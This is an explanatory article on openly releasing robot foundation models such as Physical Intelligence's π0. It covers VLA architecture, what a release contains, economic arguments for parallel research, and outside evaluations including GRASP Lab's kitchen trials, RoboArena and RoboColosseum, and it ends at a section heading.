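# Open release of robot foundation models and the case for experiments by many labs

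## What is a robot foundation model, and what does releasing one involve?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on data from many robots and tasks, which other people can adapt to their own robots and tasks. Most robots run much more specialized software. A factory arm repeats the same weld all day, and even research robots that learn from examples have usually had a separate program for each machine, task and room. A foundation model would give these robots a common starting point, much as a single language model can now be used for translation, programming and trivia.

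Some developers publish their robot foundation models for anyone to download, usually arguing that robotics will advance faster if many laboratories can experiment with them. Others keep their models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. "Releasing" a model can mean several things.

### From camera images to movements

A robot's *policy* is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. In a robot foundation model, the policy is a neural network. The most common kind is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

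Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, was the first VLA. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes one of its tasks, in which a robot had to move a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift. The model received an image from the robot's camera and a question asking what the robot should do next. It returned a string of numbers, seven of which set a target for the gripper: three for its position, three for its angle and one for how far to open. The arm moved a few inches towards the target, the camera took a new picture, and the model got the same question again. A task like this might take dozens of rounds.

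Newer models produce movements in batches. The main example below is π0 ("pi-zero"), from the company Physical Intelligence. It takes in two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints, and it outputs an *action chunk* of 50 movements (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024). That is one second of motion on a robot that takes 50 commands a second. The robot carries out the first half and then gets a new chunk, computed from new images. Each computation takes about 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

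π0 generates the chunk by a method called flow matching. It starts from 50 "movements" of pure random noise and corrects them in ten small steps. If A is the current chunk and o is what the robot observes, the network computes a direction v(A, o), and the program replaces A with A + 0.1 × v(A, o). The network learned these directions from recorded movements with noise mixed into them, where the recording itself supplies the right answer.

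A VLA is built from a *vision-language model*, a network already trained on images and text from the web. That training supplies knowledge missing from the robot data. In the Taylor Swift task, for example, none of RT-2's robot recordings had anything to do with Taylor Swift, so the model must have learned to link her name to her face from the web. The robot data only had to teach it to move a can.

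The value of this head start is harder to measure. In Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024), the post that announced the model, π0 averages about 0.88 out of 1 over five household tasks, and a version built without the vision-language model averages about 0.31. But that version is also one-seventh the size, and Black and colleagues concede that a fair comparison is difficult. Kadam and Parsa's survey of the field, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), reports a narrower result for the successor model π0.5. Continuing to mix web data into the robot training helped mainly with objects that the robot data lacked, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

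A *world action model* starts from a different place: a model pretrained to generate video. A person about to move a cup can picture the movement and also where the cup will end up, and *LaLa-World* (2026) uses this example to explain what an ordinary VLA leaves out. In symbols, a VLA estimates p(A | o), the probability of a run of actions given the observation. A world action model estimates p(V, A | o), where V stands for the video frames that should follow. (Some authors use the term more loosely. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) also counts policies that only borrow features from a video model.)

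Kadam and Parsa describe a trade-off between the two families. A model can learn from video how scenes change over time, without any record of motor commands, but video models are weaker at following language and take a lot of computing power to run. DreamZero, a world action model with 14 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers in a network), needed a 38-fold speed-up to reach about seven updates a second. Its developers trained it on only about 500 hours of robot data and report more than twice the average task progress of leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks.

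### Why robot data is scarce

Developers of language models can draw on a large share of the text on the web, but there is no comparable ready-made store of robot data. A useful robot recording must match camera images with the exact commands that moved the joints, and such recordings exist only where somebody ran a robot and saved them.

Robot training data usually comes from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer logs everything. Lee recounts that Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots to collect the data behind RT-2, and that its workers teleoperated the robots through more than 130,000 attempts over 17 months. π0 trained on over 10,000 hours of robot data. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about five years of one operator's labour, not counting the robots, the repairs and the time spent resetting the table.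 Labs can also pool their recordings, as in Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million from 21 institutions. Developers have also turned to simulation and to video of people using their hands, though such video contains no robot commands.

Data collected on one robot is also hard to use on another. An *embodiment* is a particular robot body with its arms, grippers, cameras and controls, and the same list of numbers means different things on different bodies. A single arm in π0's training set needs seven numbers per movement. The largest robot the format allows, with two arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down, needs 18. Black and colleagues give every robot 18 slots and fill the unused ones with zeros, so one network can train on all of them. This shared format doesn't give the network any information about how an unfamiliar arm will respond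 or how the view changes when a camera is mounted somewhere else.

That is mostly done through *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data from one's own robot or task. A *zero-shot* test is a trial of the model on a task or in a place without any such training. In the π0 experiments, the simplest tasks took 5 hours of fine-tuning data and the most complex took 100 or more.

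### The parts of a release

Training produces a file of *weights*, the numbers the network learned. With software that can use them, the weights are enough to run the model and train it further. A full release would include six more parts.

| Part | What it lets an outsider do | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, alter it, train it further, keep a copy | The outsider must train a model from the beginning or use the developer's service |
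| Inference code | Feed in images and get movements out | The outsider has a file of numbers and must rebuild the network from a published description, if one exists |
| Fine-tuning code | Adapt the model to another robot or task | The model still runs as it is, but adapting it means writing a training program first |
| Training data | Check what the model has met before; retrain with one source left out | Nobody outside can be sure that a "new" test task was new, or trace a skill to the data behind it |
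| Training recipe | Repeat the original training run | Even someone with all the data has to guess how the developer mixed, filtered and scheduled it |
| Licence | Use, change and pass on the model lawfully | The download works, but copyright law by default gives no permission to redistribute it or build on it |
| Robot designs | Build the body the model trained on | The outsider must use a different body, and a failure may come from the model or from the mismatch |

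The training recipe matters more than it may seem. π0's training data contains far more laundry folding than some other tasks, so its developers reduced the influence of the larger tasks by weighting each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is its number of samples. A combination with a hundred times the data therefore counts only about seven times as much. Anyone who had the recordings but didn't know about this weighting would train a noticeably different model. Some developers publish model weights and code with little of this detail. NVIDIA has documented the last three versions of its GR00T robot model only in release notes, and Kadam and Parsa say that outsiders cannot check the data and evaluations behind them as they could with a paper.

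A model has *open weights* if anyone may download its weights, whether or not the data and training code come with them. In the strict sense, it is *open source* only if the release also provides what people need to study and rebuild the model, including the training data and recipe. Developers often say "open source" when they mean open weights.

*Hosted access* means using a model over the internet, on the developer's computers, without receiving the weights. Physical Intelligence opened a service of this kind in beta in October 2026. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers upload recordings from their own robots, start a fine-tuning run on machines the company manages, and then run the resulting model through an online gateway that sends movements back to the robot. Customers can therefore adapt and test a model without owning a large graphics card.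 They cannot look inside the network, change how it trains beyond the options offered, or keep an old version after the developer withdraws it. The robot also depends on its internet connection, and the company reports that some early users had network trouble.

Access to a model is hosted if someone other than the user holds the weights. If a laboratory downloads open weights, puts them on its own server and streams the movements to its robot, its access is not hosted, even if the server is far away.

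### A worked example: openpi

openpi is the public code repository through which Physical Intelligence released π0 in February 2025. Its documentation, Physical Intelligence's *openpi*, covers three types of model. The first is π0 itself. The second, π0-FAST, writes its movements out one symbol after another, as a language model writes words. It follows instructions somewhat better than π0 and costs four to five times as much to run. The third is π0.5, an upgrade that copes better with unfamiliar surroundings.

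In a copy of the documentation from August 2026, these three types come as ten *checkpoints*, or saved sets of weights. Three are base checkpoints, one for each type, which had their pretraining on more than 10,000 hours of robot data and are meant for fine-tuning. The other seven have already had fine-tuning for something particular:

- three for DROID, a research setup built around a single Franka arm, with a public dataset of its own;
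- three for ALOHA, a low-cost robot with two arms, to fold towels, unpack a food container and take the cap off a pen;
- one for LIBERO, a set of simulated test tasks.

The hardware needed depends on the task. Running a model takes a graphics card with more than 8 GB of memory. This is consistent with the size of π0, whose 3.3 billion weights fill 6.6 GB at two bytes each. Light fine-tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the released weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It takes more than 22.5 GB, and a high-end gaming card such as the RTX 4090 has just enough. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so the computer must also store a correction for each one and the training program's running statistics. This takes more than 70 GB, which requires a data-centre card such as an A100 or H100.

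To adapt a base model, a user converts recordings from the robot into a standard format, writes a configuration that maps the robot's cameras and joints to the model's inputs and outputs, and runs the training script. The adapted model then runs on a server, which the robot queries for movements. In its release post, Physical Intelligence (2025) estimated from its own experiments that 1 to 20 hours of data is enough for a variety of tasks, whereas the hardest tasks in the π0 paper took 100 hours or more. The company also warned that it had developed π0 for its own robots, which differ from DROID and ALOHA, and that the model "may or may not work" for other people.

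Of the items in the table above, openpi supplies the weights, the inference code and the fine-tuning code. Ecosyste.ms' *openpi*, an index entry from February 2025, lists the repository's licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification. That licence does not automatically cover the weights, which are stored elsewhere, so a company planning a product would want to check the terms for both the code and the weights.

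The release covers the other parts less fully. The release post's list of contents includes no robot designs or pretraining data. Some of that data is public, but by Black and colleagues' account open datasets made up only 9.1% of π0's training mixture, and the company recorded the rest on its own robots. The recipe is partly available through the π0 paper, which describes the main choices, and the repository, which since June 2025 has had instructions for training on the full DROID dataset. The company calls this training an approximate version of the process behind one of its own checkpoints. An outsider can therefore run, adapt and inspect π0, but cannot rebuild it. The company's website lists the release as "Open Sourcing π0", but in the strict sense it is an open-weights release with open code.

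openpi also stops short of the company's newest work. Physical Intelligence announced a model called π*0.6 in November 2025 and another, π0.7, in April 2026, and the August 2026 copy of the documentation lists neither.

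## Why might many labs learn faster than one?

Physical Intelligence wrote in its announcement that it was releasing π0 because many questions remained about how to build general-purpose robot models and how people would use them, and the robotics community would have to work together to answer them. The company hoped that outsiders would find new uses for π0, share larger datasets and develop new technologies, much as they had with open language models.

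The company's founders have since explained the reasoning, mostly in interviews, roughly as follows. A developer can't predict what a new model will be able to do, so somebody has to test it. Testing robots is slow, and each lab has only a few robots and rooms. Nobody knows which methods will work best, so it helps if many groups try different ones. Shared weights let those groups skip the most expensive part of the work. Meanwhile, robot makers and users gain experience they will need when better models arrive.

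Each of these claims is plausible, but they don't all support releasing weights in particular, and two of them pull against each other.

### Developers can't predict what their models will do

Karol Hausman, the chief executive of Physical Intelligence, made the first claim in a podcast recorded in late 2025, Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. When asked where the company's models were ready for use, he said he didn't have a good estimate. He said a team trains a model as well as it can, and then "you kind of have to test it". The company released its models, he said, so that its own team would not be the bottleneck in finding out what they could do. Outsiders had since applied them to driving, surgical robots and agriculture, a wider range than the company had imagined.

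Hausman didn't say how well any of these attempts went. His colleague Tobias Springenberg added that the models probably needed a lot more work before businesses could rely on them day to day.

The developers' surprise seems genuine, though. In The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, an interview with another of the company's founders, Levine recalls watching a laundry robot in late 2024 pull two shirts out of a hamper at once. He assumed the attempt was over, but the robot put both shirts on the table, untangled them, put one back and began folding the other. In a later test, a robot that was supposed to put away kitchen utensils couldn't open the drawer, so it opened the oven next to it and started putting the utensils in there. A test plan would have been very unlikely to include either event.

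Newer models have not become much easier to predict. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes an attempt to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot got partway with only a one-sentence instruction and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The staff then searched the training data to find out how the model had learned what an air fryer was. It took them a long time to find two recordings of a robot closing one and some related material in the public DROID dataset. People who have this much trouble explaining a success, even with access to all the data, will probably also miss some failures.

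### Testing a robot takes a robot

The developer of a language model can run thousands of test questions overnight, but each robot trial requires a robot, some objects and usually a person to put the objects back. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists some of the factors that vary between trials: the camera's viewpoint, the wording of the instruction, the starting positions of the robot and the objects, and the height of the table. Five such factors with five values each make 3,125 combinations. At five minutes per trial, testing each combination once would take about 260 hours. The study used more than 700 real trials for each of three tasks.

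A developer also has to compare many versions of a model. *X2Real* (2026) identifies this as a particular difficulty for general-purpose policies, because the number of available robots and test environments limits how many training set-ups and checkpoints anyone can try on real hardware.

Physical Intelligence had few environments of its own at first. Chelsea Finn said in the No Priors podcast episode *The Robotics Revolution, with Physical Intelligence’s Cofounder Chelsea Finn* (March 2025) that the company had collected the data for its October 2024 π0 announcement in three buildings.

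Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model fails in 1 of every 50 settings, perhaps because of a certain kind of lighting. A lab that tests 5 settings has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.98⁵). If 100 labs test 5 different settings each, the chance that at least one of them sees it is more than 99.99% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰), and about ten of them should see it.

The chance of finding the failure depends on the number of distinct settings, and more labs help only by adding settings. If the 100 labs have such similar rooms that they amount to only 50 distinct settings, the chance falls to 64%. A single company that tested in 149 different places would have a 95% chance of finding the failure by itself. A well-funded developer could feasibly do this. According to AI Engineer's *Robotics* (2025), a written version of a talk by two Physical Intelligence researchers, the company's experiments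 with π0.5 used training data from up to 104 locations.

A single lab can also choose its trials more cleverly. The 700-trial study tested a method that uses the results so far to pick the most informative conditions to try next, and it beat choosing them at random. Simulation helps too, since a lab can run many simulated robots at once. But it can only partly replace real trials, because simulators often model sensor noise, delays and the details of how objects touch inaccurately.

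Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoboArena* that testing robots in one very large centre scales badly, because someone has to maintain a large fleet, reproduce each scene and its lighting, and deal with manufacturing differences between supposedly identical machines. They propose letting each lab choose its own scene and task. An evaluator runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions and records which did better, without knowing which is which. In this *pairwise evaluation*, only the two runs within a pair have to match.

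An earlier project that pooled results across institutions had to retrain its policies for every new site and task, so it covered only a few. A robot foundation model can run in a new place without retraining, at least on a type of robot it was trained on. That makes testing by many labs much more practical.

### Nobody knows which method will work

Levine contrasts robotics with language modeling, where developers now have a method that improves fairly predictably with more data and larger models. He says roboticists are still working out what to scale up, which makes progress hard to forecast.

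Developers are taking different approaches. Physical Intelligence has relied heavily on recordings from its own robots. INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, first taught a vision-language model to judge distances and positions in three dimensions, using data unrelated to robots. INSAIT's *SPEAR-1* reports that the resulting robot model did 57% better than π0-FAST with about one-twentieth of the robot data. Runway, known for video generation, started from a video model. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for its world action model on 120 benchmark tasks, compared with 28% for π0.5. Both comparisons come from the developers themselves, and Runway's model still failed more than half the time. But a company that already has 10,000 hours of robot recordings has less reason to look for ways to do without them.

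The economist Richard Nelson studied a similar problem for the US Air Force, which was whether to develop one aircraft design at a time or several at once. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody is sure which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Nelson illustrated this with a fighter aircraft in a 1961 paper. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through the numbers and adds a comparison that Nelson left out.

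Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design that takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a poor design only if it has no good one. The table shows the expected results of four plans. Its last column includes Nelson's assumed cost of delay, $1 million per month.

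| Plan | Development cost | Time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months | $146 million |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second reduces the risk of having to finish a poor design. Given Nelson's cost of delay, building three at once is best, and a fourth would cost more than it saves. Nelson took this as a reason to be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

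Scherer added the last row. Trying the designs in turn and stopping at the first good one has the lowest development cost. It is also the slowest plan, and is better than the parallel ones only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. So the case for many simultaneous attempts depends mainly on the value of speed. It will be much less persuasive to someone who sees no hurry to develop capable robots, or who would prefer them to arrive later.

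Scherer also argues that doing more projects in sequence makes sense if the lessons from each one help the next. Parallel work looks better if the teams can learn from each other as they go, or if more than one success is worth having. Robotics seems to fit the conditions for parallel work fairly well, since a good policy for folding laundry can't replace one that picks fruit.

Nelson's Air Force paid for all the prototypes and could make sure that they differed, but independent robotics labs choose their own projects, and often choose similar ones. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many ways to approach a scientific problem are public knowledge, so labs that read the same papers may well end up with the same idea. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, which models competing firms, finds that some duplication is worthwhile under uncertainty,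 but that competition can produce too much of it.

Even when the attempts are all different, each one adds less than the one before. Suppose that the quality of research attempts follows a bell curve and the field keeps the best one. The table gives the expected quality of that best attempt, in standard deviations above the average.

| Independent attempts | Expected best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
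| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The first nine extra attempts raise the expected quality of the best one more than the next ninety do. If a few ideas are far better than all the rest, which may be true of research, large numbers of attempts are worth more than this comparison suggests. The field also has to recognize the best attempt, and because robot tests are slow and noisy, it will sometimes pick the wrong one.

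### Shared weights make attempts cheaper and more alike

Few labs could take part if each had to train its own model from scratch. In the talk that AI Engineer wrote up, the Physical Intelligence researchers said their operators recorded demonstrations around the clock, and after six months the company had about 10,000 hours of successful ones. Springenberg estimated that the data pipeline, including selection and quality control, was more than half the work.

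If 100 labs each collected 10,000 hours of data, the total would be a million hours. If one company collects 10,000 hours and shares the weights, and each lab adds 20 hours for fine-tuning, the total is 12,000. Without the shared weights, most of the labs would never have started. This matches Scherer's finding, from a simulation where a few outcomes are far more valuable than the rest, that more trials are worth running when each one is cheaper.

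However, labs that start from the same weights are no longer making independent attempts. Their models share an architecture and a training history, and probably many of the same weaknesses. In the bell-curve example, if the quality of any two attempts has a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 100 falls from 2.5 to about 1.8 standard deviations, which is about the same as the expected best of 16 fully independent attempts.

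Using the same model helps labs find failures, because a weakness that one lab finds is likely to affect the others, but it is a real disadvantage when they are looking for better methods. A lab that fine-tunes π0 on a new gripper learns little about whether π0's developers should have used more video or a different architecture. INSAIT and Runway tested their ideas by training their own robot models instead of fine-tuning π0, though INSAIT saved a great deal of work by starting from an existing vision-language model. Labs that want to try a different pretraining method would benefit more from the data and the training recipe, which most of these releases leave out.

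Differences between robots matter as well. In Atreya and colleagues' network, evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks, but all used the same type of arm and gripper. They could find a problem with cluttered tables, but not one that affects only robots with two arms.

### Getting robots and people ready

Finn gave a reason that has more to do with preparing the world for better models than with improving the model. She expects both models and robots to be much better in one to three years, and by then she wants sturdier robots and more people who know what it takes to use such models. Physical Intelligence has given robot designs to hardware companies for the same purpose. She told No Priors that this sometimes shocks people who ask her about intellectual property, but that she worries less about competitors than about nobody solving the problem.

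This part of the argument assumes less than the others, because it holds even if nobody publishes anything. A company that builds farm robots might spend a year learning how to mount cameras, record demonstrations and recover from a stuck gripper, and it would keep most of that knowledge even if π0 never worked well on its machines.

Some of the experience will go out of date, though. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 can make espresso and fold laundry as well as earlier models that needed special training for each task. If that trend continues, skill at fine-tuning will matter less, but skill at building reliable robots and noticing when they fail should stay useful.

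Finn's other reason was recruitment. Good researchers want to discuss their ideas and get credit for them, and she thinks the company needs the best researchers to succeed. But the company could offer much of that discussion and credit by publishing papers, without releasing any weights.

Other developers emphasize different things. INSAIT comes closest to the argument about shared learning. It says that robot data is hard, slow and expensive to collect, and that further progress will take collective effort across institutions and industries. Runway emphasizes American leadership in robotics and letting hardware developers run, inspect and adapt a model on their own terms. A robot maker might value that independence highly without having any interest in helping the field learn.

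### The results have to get back to someone

In the example of the 100 labs, about ten run into the failure. If each of those has only a one-in-ten chance of reporting it, the probability that anyone else hears about it drops from near certainty to 62%. And a report that only one or two people read may not change the next model.

An open licence doesn't prevent this. Under the Apache 2.0 licence on openpi's code, people who redistribute it must keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. They don't have to publish results, report failures or return data. In the release post, Physical Intelligence asked users for feedback by email or through GitHub, which hosts the code, and said it hoped everyone who tried the models would send some.

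Many users have reasons not to share what they learn. A company that discovers why its robot keeps dropping boxes may want to keep that from its competitors. An academic group will usually find it easier to publish a new method than a list of tasks on which an old one failed. Levine says that robotics has never really embraced sharing data. He considers this a problem because he doesn't think anyone can build a true foundation model from a single application. A model trained only on data from a welding robot, for example, may learn little except welding, even if the robot records a million welds a month.

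Atreya and colleagues addressed the problem by making reporting part of each test. After each comparison, the recordings, scores and a written explanation of the evaluator's preference go to a central server. The server therefore collects failures as well as successes, without anyone having to decide whether they are worth writing up.

When data does reach the people who train the next model, it can help a lot. Physical Intelligence (2026) worked with Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry for paying customers, and compared two versions of π0.6. Both were fine-tuned for Weave's task, but only one had also seen Weave's data during pretraining. That version had 42% fewer episodes of repeatedly missed grasps per load of laundry, and people had to step in half as often. The partners reported these results themselves, and the results cover only Weave's task, so they aren't evidence that anyone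 else's robot improved. They also depended on Weave's working relationship with the developer, which someone who only downloads the weights doesn't have.

Physical Intelligence now applies the same reasoning to its hosted service. When it opened the beta in October 2026, it wrote, "The more our models are used, the more we learn how to improve them." It argued that construction, surgery and warehouse work each need their own company, and that the task would be overwhelming if each one had to solve robot intelligence from scratch. After four days of working with the service, one early user, a robot maker called Almond, had its robot smoothing the rough edges off spacers, parts that go into the robot itself.

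A developer may well learn more from users through a hosted service than through a download, because the customers' data is on its machines and it can at least see what people are attempting. The evaluators in Atreya and colleagues' network didn't need the weights either. They received the network address of a server that ran each policy and sent back movements. The need for wide testing is therefore a reason to give many people access, and open weights are only one way to do that.

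A lab would need a model's weights to experiment on the model itself, for example to add INSAIT's three-dimensional training to π0.5 or to find out which part of the network makes the robot reach for the oven.

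## What have outside labs found by testing released models?

In 2025 the GRASP Lab, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania, downloaded π0-FAST-DROID, the version of π0-FAST for the DROID setup, and tested it in a mock kitchen. *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* describes more than 300 trials on a single Franka arm, with one camera on the wrist and another to the side. The group didn't calibrate the cameras or tune anything for the room.

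The researchers made up tasks as they went along, much as people do with a new chatbot, and moved objects and cameras around to look for weaknesses. They scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for how much of the task the robot got through, and the average was 42.3. Complete successes were rarer. The robot succeeded in 24% of pick-and-place trials, 28.5% of trials with drawers, cabinets and other moving parts, and 19.4% of trials with cloth or newspaper. With two coffee machines it made almost no progress. (These category figures need some caution, because the write-up gives identical progress and success rates for two unrelated categories, which looks like a copying error.)

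The group was still impressed that the robot could pick up a transparent bottle, find a toy fish on a brightly coloured board game, and keep working while people walked about in view. GRASP Lab points out that in earlier decades of robotics, a team could not download another team's controller and use it right away, even for basic tasks.

### What went wrong in the kitchen

Small changes in wording had a large effect on whether the robot succeeded. It wandered about and never succeeded when the researchers told it to "close the toilet" (a toy one), but it succeeded every time when they told it to close the white lid of the toilet. It put a can into "the red tray" in 58.3% of trials and into "the tray" in none. Given a string of random letters, it picked up marker pens. Pens make up about a sixth of the objects in the DROID dataset, so the model may have defaulted to the objects most common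 in its training data. Outsiders can make that connection only because the dataset is public.

The robot also tended to freeze partway through a task, for example after taking hold of a drawer handle. According to GRASP Lab, this happens because nothing moves in most of the training images that show a gripper on a handle, and the model always chooses the most likely next movement. Staff at Physical Intelligence suggested adding some randomness to that choice, so that the robot would occasionally pull. Other pauses occurred because the model sometimes produced 79 numbers, which can't be divided evenly into movements of eight numbers each. The software then kept the robot still until the next attempt. The group traced this error through a discussion on GitHub.

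The robot also misjudged heights, so it often knocked a bottle against the bowl it was supposed to go in, and telling the robot to lift higher didn't help. The robot had no safety constraints and sometimes hit or gripped a person's hand.

A few tests were more controlled. When the researchers covered the wrist camera, the robot froze in all four trials of a task it otherwise completed every time. When they covered the side camera partway through, it still succeeded in two of four trials. Four trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the model relies mainly on the wrist camera.

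GRASP Lab calls its trials a "vibe-check" rather than a rigorous benchmark. The group tested only one model, so it had nothing to compare the 42.3 with, and its kitchen may have been unusually easy or hard. The trials weren't completely independent of the developer, since Karl Pertsch of Physical Intelligence commented on a draft. In *Evaluating pi0 in the Wild*, a poster about the same trials, Wang, Leonard and colleagues wrote that testing π0 in one research lab was far from enough, and asked others to try it and share what they found.

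### RoboArena: blind comparisons at seven universities

Members of the Pennsylvania group also joined RoboArena, the testing network that Atreya and colleagues set up in 2025. One comparison works as follows:

1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and sends back two network addresses, without saying which models are behind them.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, such as "put the yellow ducks in the mug".
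3. The evaluator runs policy A until it finishes or runs out of time, restores the scene as closely as possible, and runs policy B.
4. The evaluator gives each run a progress score from 0 to 100, says which policy was better and briefly explains why, and the server updates the ranking.

Evaluators' scores and preferences disagreed in 11% of comparisons, so it was useful to ask for both. In one comparison, both policies closed a drawer most of the way. The first moved directly to the drawer, while the second turned to some plastic food before returning to the drawer. The evaluator gave them equal scores but preferred the first.

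Evaluators made 612 comparisons among seven policies. Two were π0 and π0-FAST, both fine-tuned on DROID. The other five started from PaliGemma, the Google vision-language model π0 also builds on, and differed mainly in how they represented movements. The seven were all the public policies the team knew of that could work on a DROID robot in a new place without further training.

### Turning comparisons into a ranking

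The usual way to turn pairwise results into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

p(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two policies of equal ability should each win half the time. If A's ability is 1 higher than B's, A should win about 73% of their comparisons, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, the model predicts that A will beat C about 88% of the time, even if nobody has run A against C. A computer finds the abilities that make the recorded results most likely.

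The formula assumes that every comparison is made under the same conditions, but in RoboArena each evaluator chooses a different task. Atreya and colleagues therefore add a term τ for the task's difficulty. In the simplest version of their model, a policy solves a task with probability σ(θ − τ), and A wins if it solves the task and B doesn't.

Suppose two policies have abilities 1 and 0. On a task of difficulty 0.5, only the better policy succeeds in 39% of comparisons, and only the worse one in 14%. On a task of difficulty 5, those figures fall to 1.8% and 0.7%, and in nearly all other comparisons both policies fail. An evaluator choosing between two failures may go by some small detail. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives these nearly random choices full weight, which makes the two policies look more alike than they are.

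The full version also allows for each policy being better at some kinds of task than others. The program sorts the comparisons into groups of similar difficulty (60 by default) using only the evaluators' preferences, so nobody has to label the tasks.

### Did it beat testing in one place?

To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, bringing the total to 612 × 7 = 4,284 episodes. Atreya and colleagues treated the order of the average progress scores as the correct ranking. They then compared it with the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy, which the π0-FAST developers had used in their own paper.

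RoboArena's rankings were much closer to the exhaustive ranking than the conventional test's were, and the version that accounted for task difficulty came closest. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

This comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because the exhaustive ranking uses the same scenes and tasks as the pairwise comparisons, and includes the same runs, while the conventional test used different tasks. It still shows that a small fixed test can rank models in the wrong order for people who care how they perform in many different rooms. A more demanding check would build one ranking from half of the sites and compare it with a ranking from the other half.

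π0-FAST came out on top. Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine helped to develop it and are also among RoboArena's authors, so this wasn't a test by disinterested outsiders. But the evaluators didn't know which policy they were running, and many of them worked at universities with no part in the model. The write-up also records plenty of π0-FAST's failures. It froze after a mistake, held on to objects it should have put down, and was worse than its rivals at using tools and at opening and closing things. When an evaluator told it to do absolutely nothing, it moved anyway.

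A few people with one robot had already found many of these kinds of failure in the Pennsylvania kitchen. RoboArena mainly added evidence of which policies had which problems. For example, the models that write out movements one symbol at a time followed instructions more precisely, while those that use flow matching did well at sliding and wiping.

The network also gave evaluators a reason to keep testing, since each comparison they run earns them a comparison of one of their own policies. By July 2026 the project had recorded 3,883 evaluation sessions, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). The 2025 paper had warned that nobody had yet tested the system against evaluators who set out to distort it. Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, wrote that the maintainers had seen some evidence of manipulation, partly thanks to tips from other roboticists,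 and had taken steps to protect the results.

### RoboColosseum: more places and more robots

For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,699 pairwise comparisons at 124 sites between 17 September and 28 October 2026. The sites included homes, libraries, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China.

This testing was wide, but it wasn't really done by many labs. The project hired up to 30 full-time operators because Nguyen and colleagues think networks of students and volunteers are hard to sustain.

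The project used four robots: the SO-101, a low-cost single arm; the Franka arm from DROID; a pair of YAM arms; and the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid. It tested five VLAs with downloadable weights and three general-purpose AI agents in two tracks.

In the Open Track, operators invented tasks and compared two systems blind, as in RoboArena. The VLAs had been trained for the type of robot but not for the task. The operators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10, and the ranking method used these ratings as initial estimates, which the results could override.

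Nguyen and colleagues split the test sites in half and compared the model rankings from each half. For the Franka and YAM robots, the two rankings put about 85% of the model pairs in the same order. For the SO-101 the figure was only 59%, where chance would give 50%, so anyone who had tested it at only half of these sites could easily have picked the wrong winner. More comparisons help, and fewer are needed if the pairs are chosen well. When a program picked the pairs whose order was most uncertain, 400 to 500 comparisons gave about 90% agreement with the final ranking, while random pairs took about 1,000.

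Absolute success rates were low. The researchers sorted the tasks into six types, such as stacking, opening things and handling cloth, and no system completed more than 13% of the tasks of any type. The systems succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks that operators rated from 1 to 4 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10.

### General-purpose agents could control the robots too

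The three agents were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. None had any demonstrations or extra training for these robots. At each step, an agent received the camera images, the joint positions and the instruction, and replied with new target joint positions and a short explanation of the move. The software checked each target against the robot's limits before the robot moved. An agent could make at most 30 decisions per trial.

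In 901 comparisons between an agent and a VLA, the agent got further in 394, the VLA in 265, and they tied in 242. On average, Opus 5.5 made 12.1 percentage points more progress than the VLAs it faced, GPT-6 Astra made 11.0 points more, and Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the Franka arm, and Opus 5.5 ranked first on the SO-101 and the YAM arms.

This result is striking because developers built the VLAs to control robots and the agents for much more general work, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. First, operators could probably often guess which system was which, because the agents send each decision to a company's server and back and so act much more slowly. The main ranking relies on whether each system completed the task, though, which leaves less room for bias than a preference does. Second, the agents didn't take part in the Fine-tune Track, where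 the VLAs did far better.

### Fine-tuning changes the order

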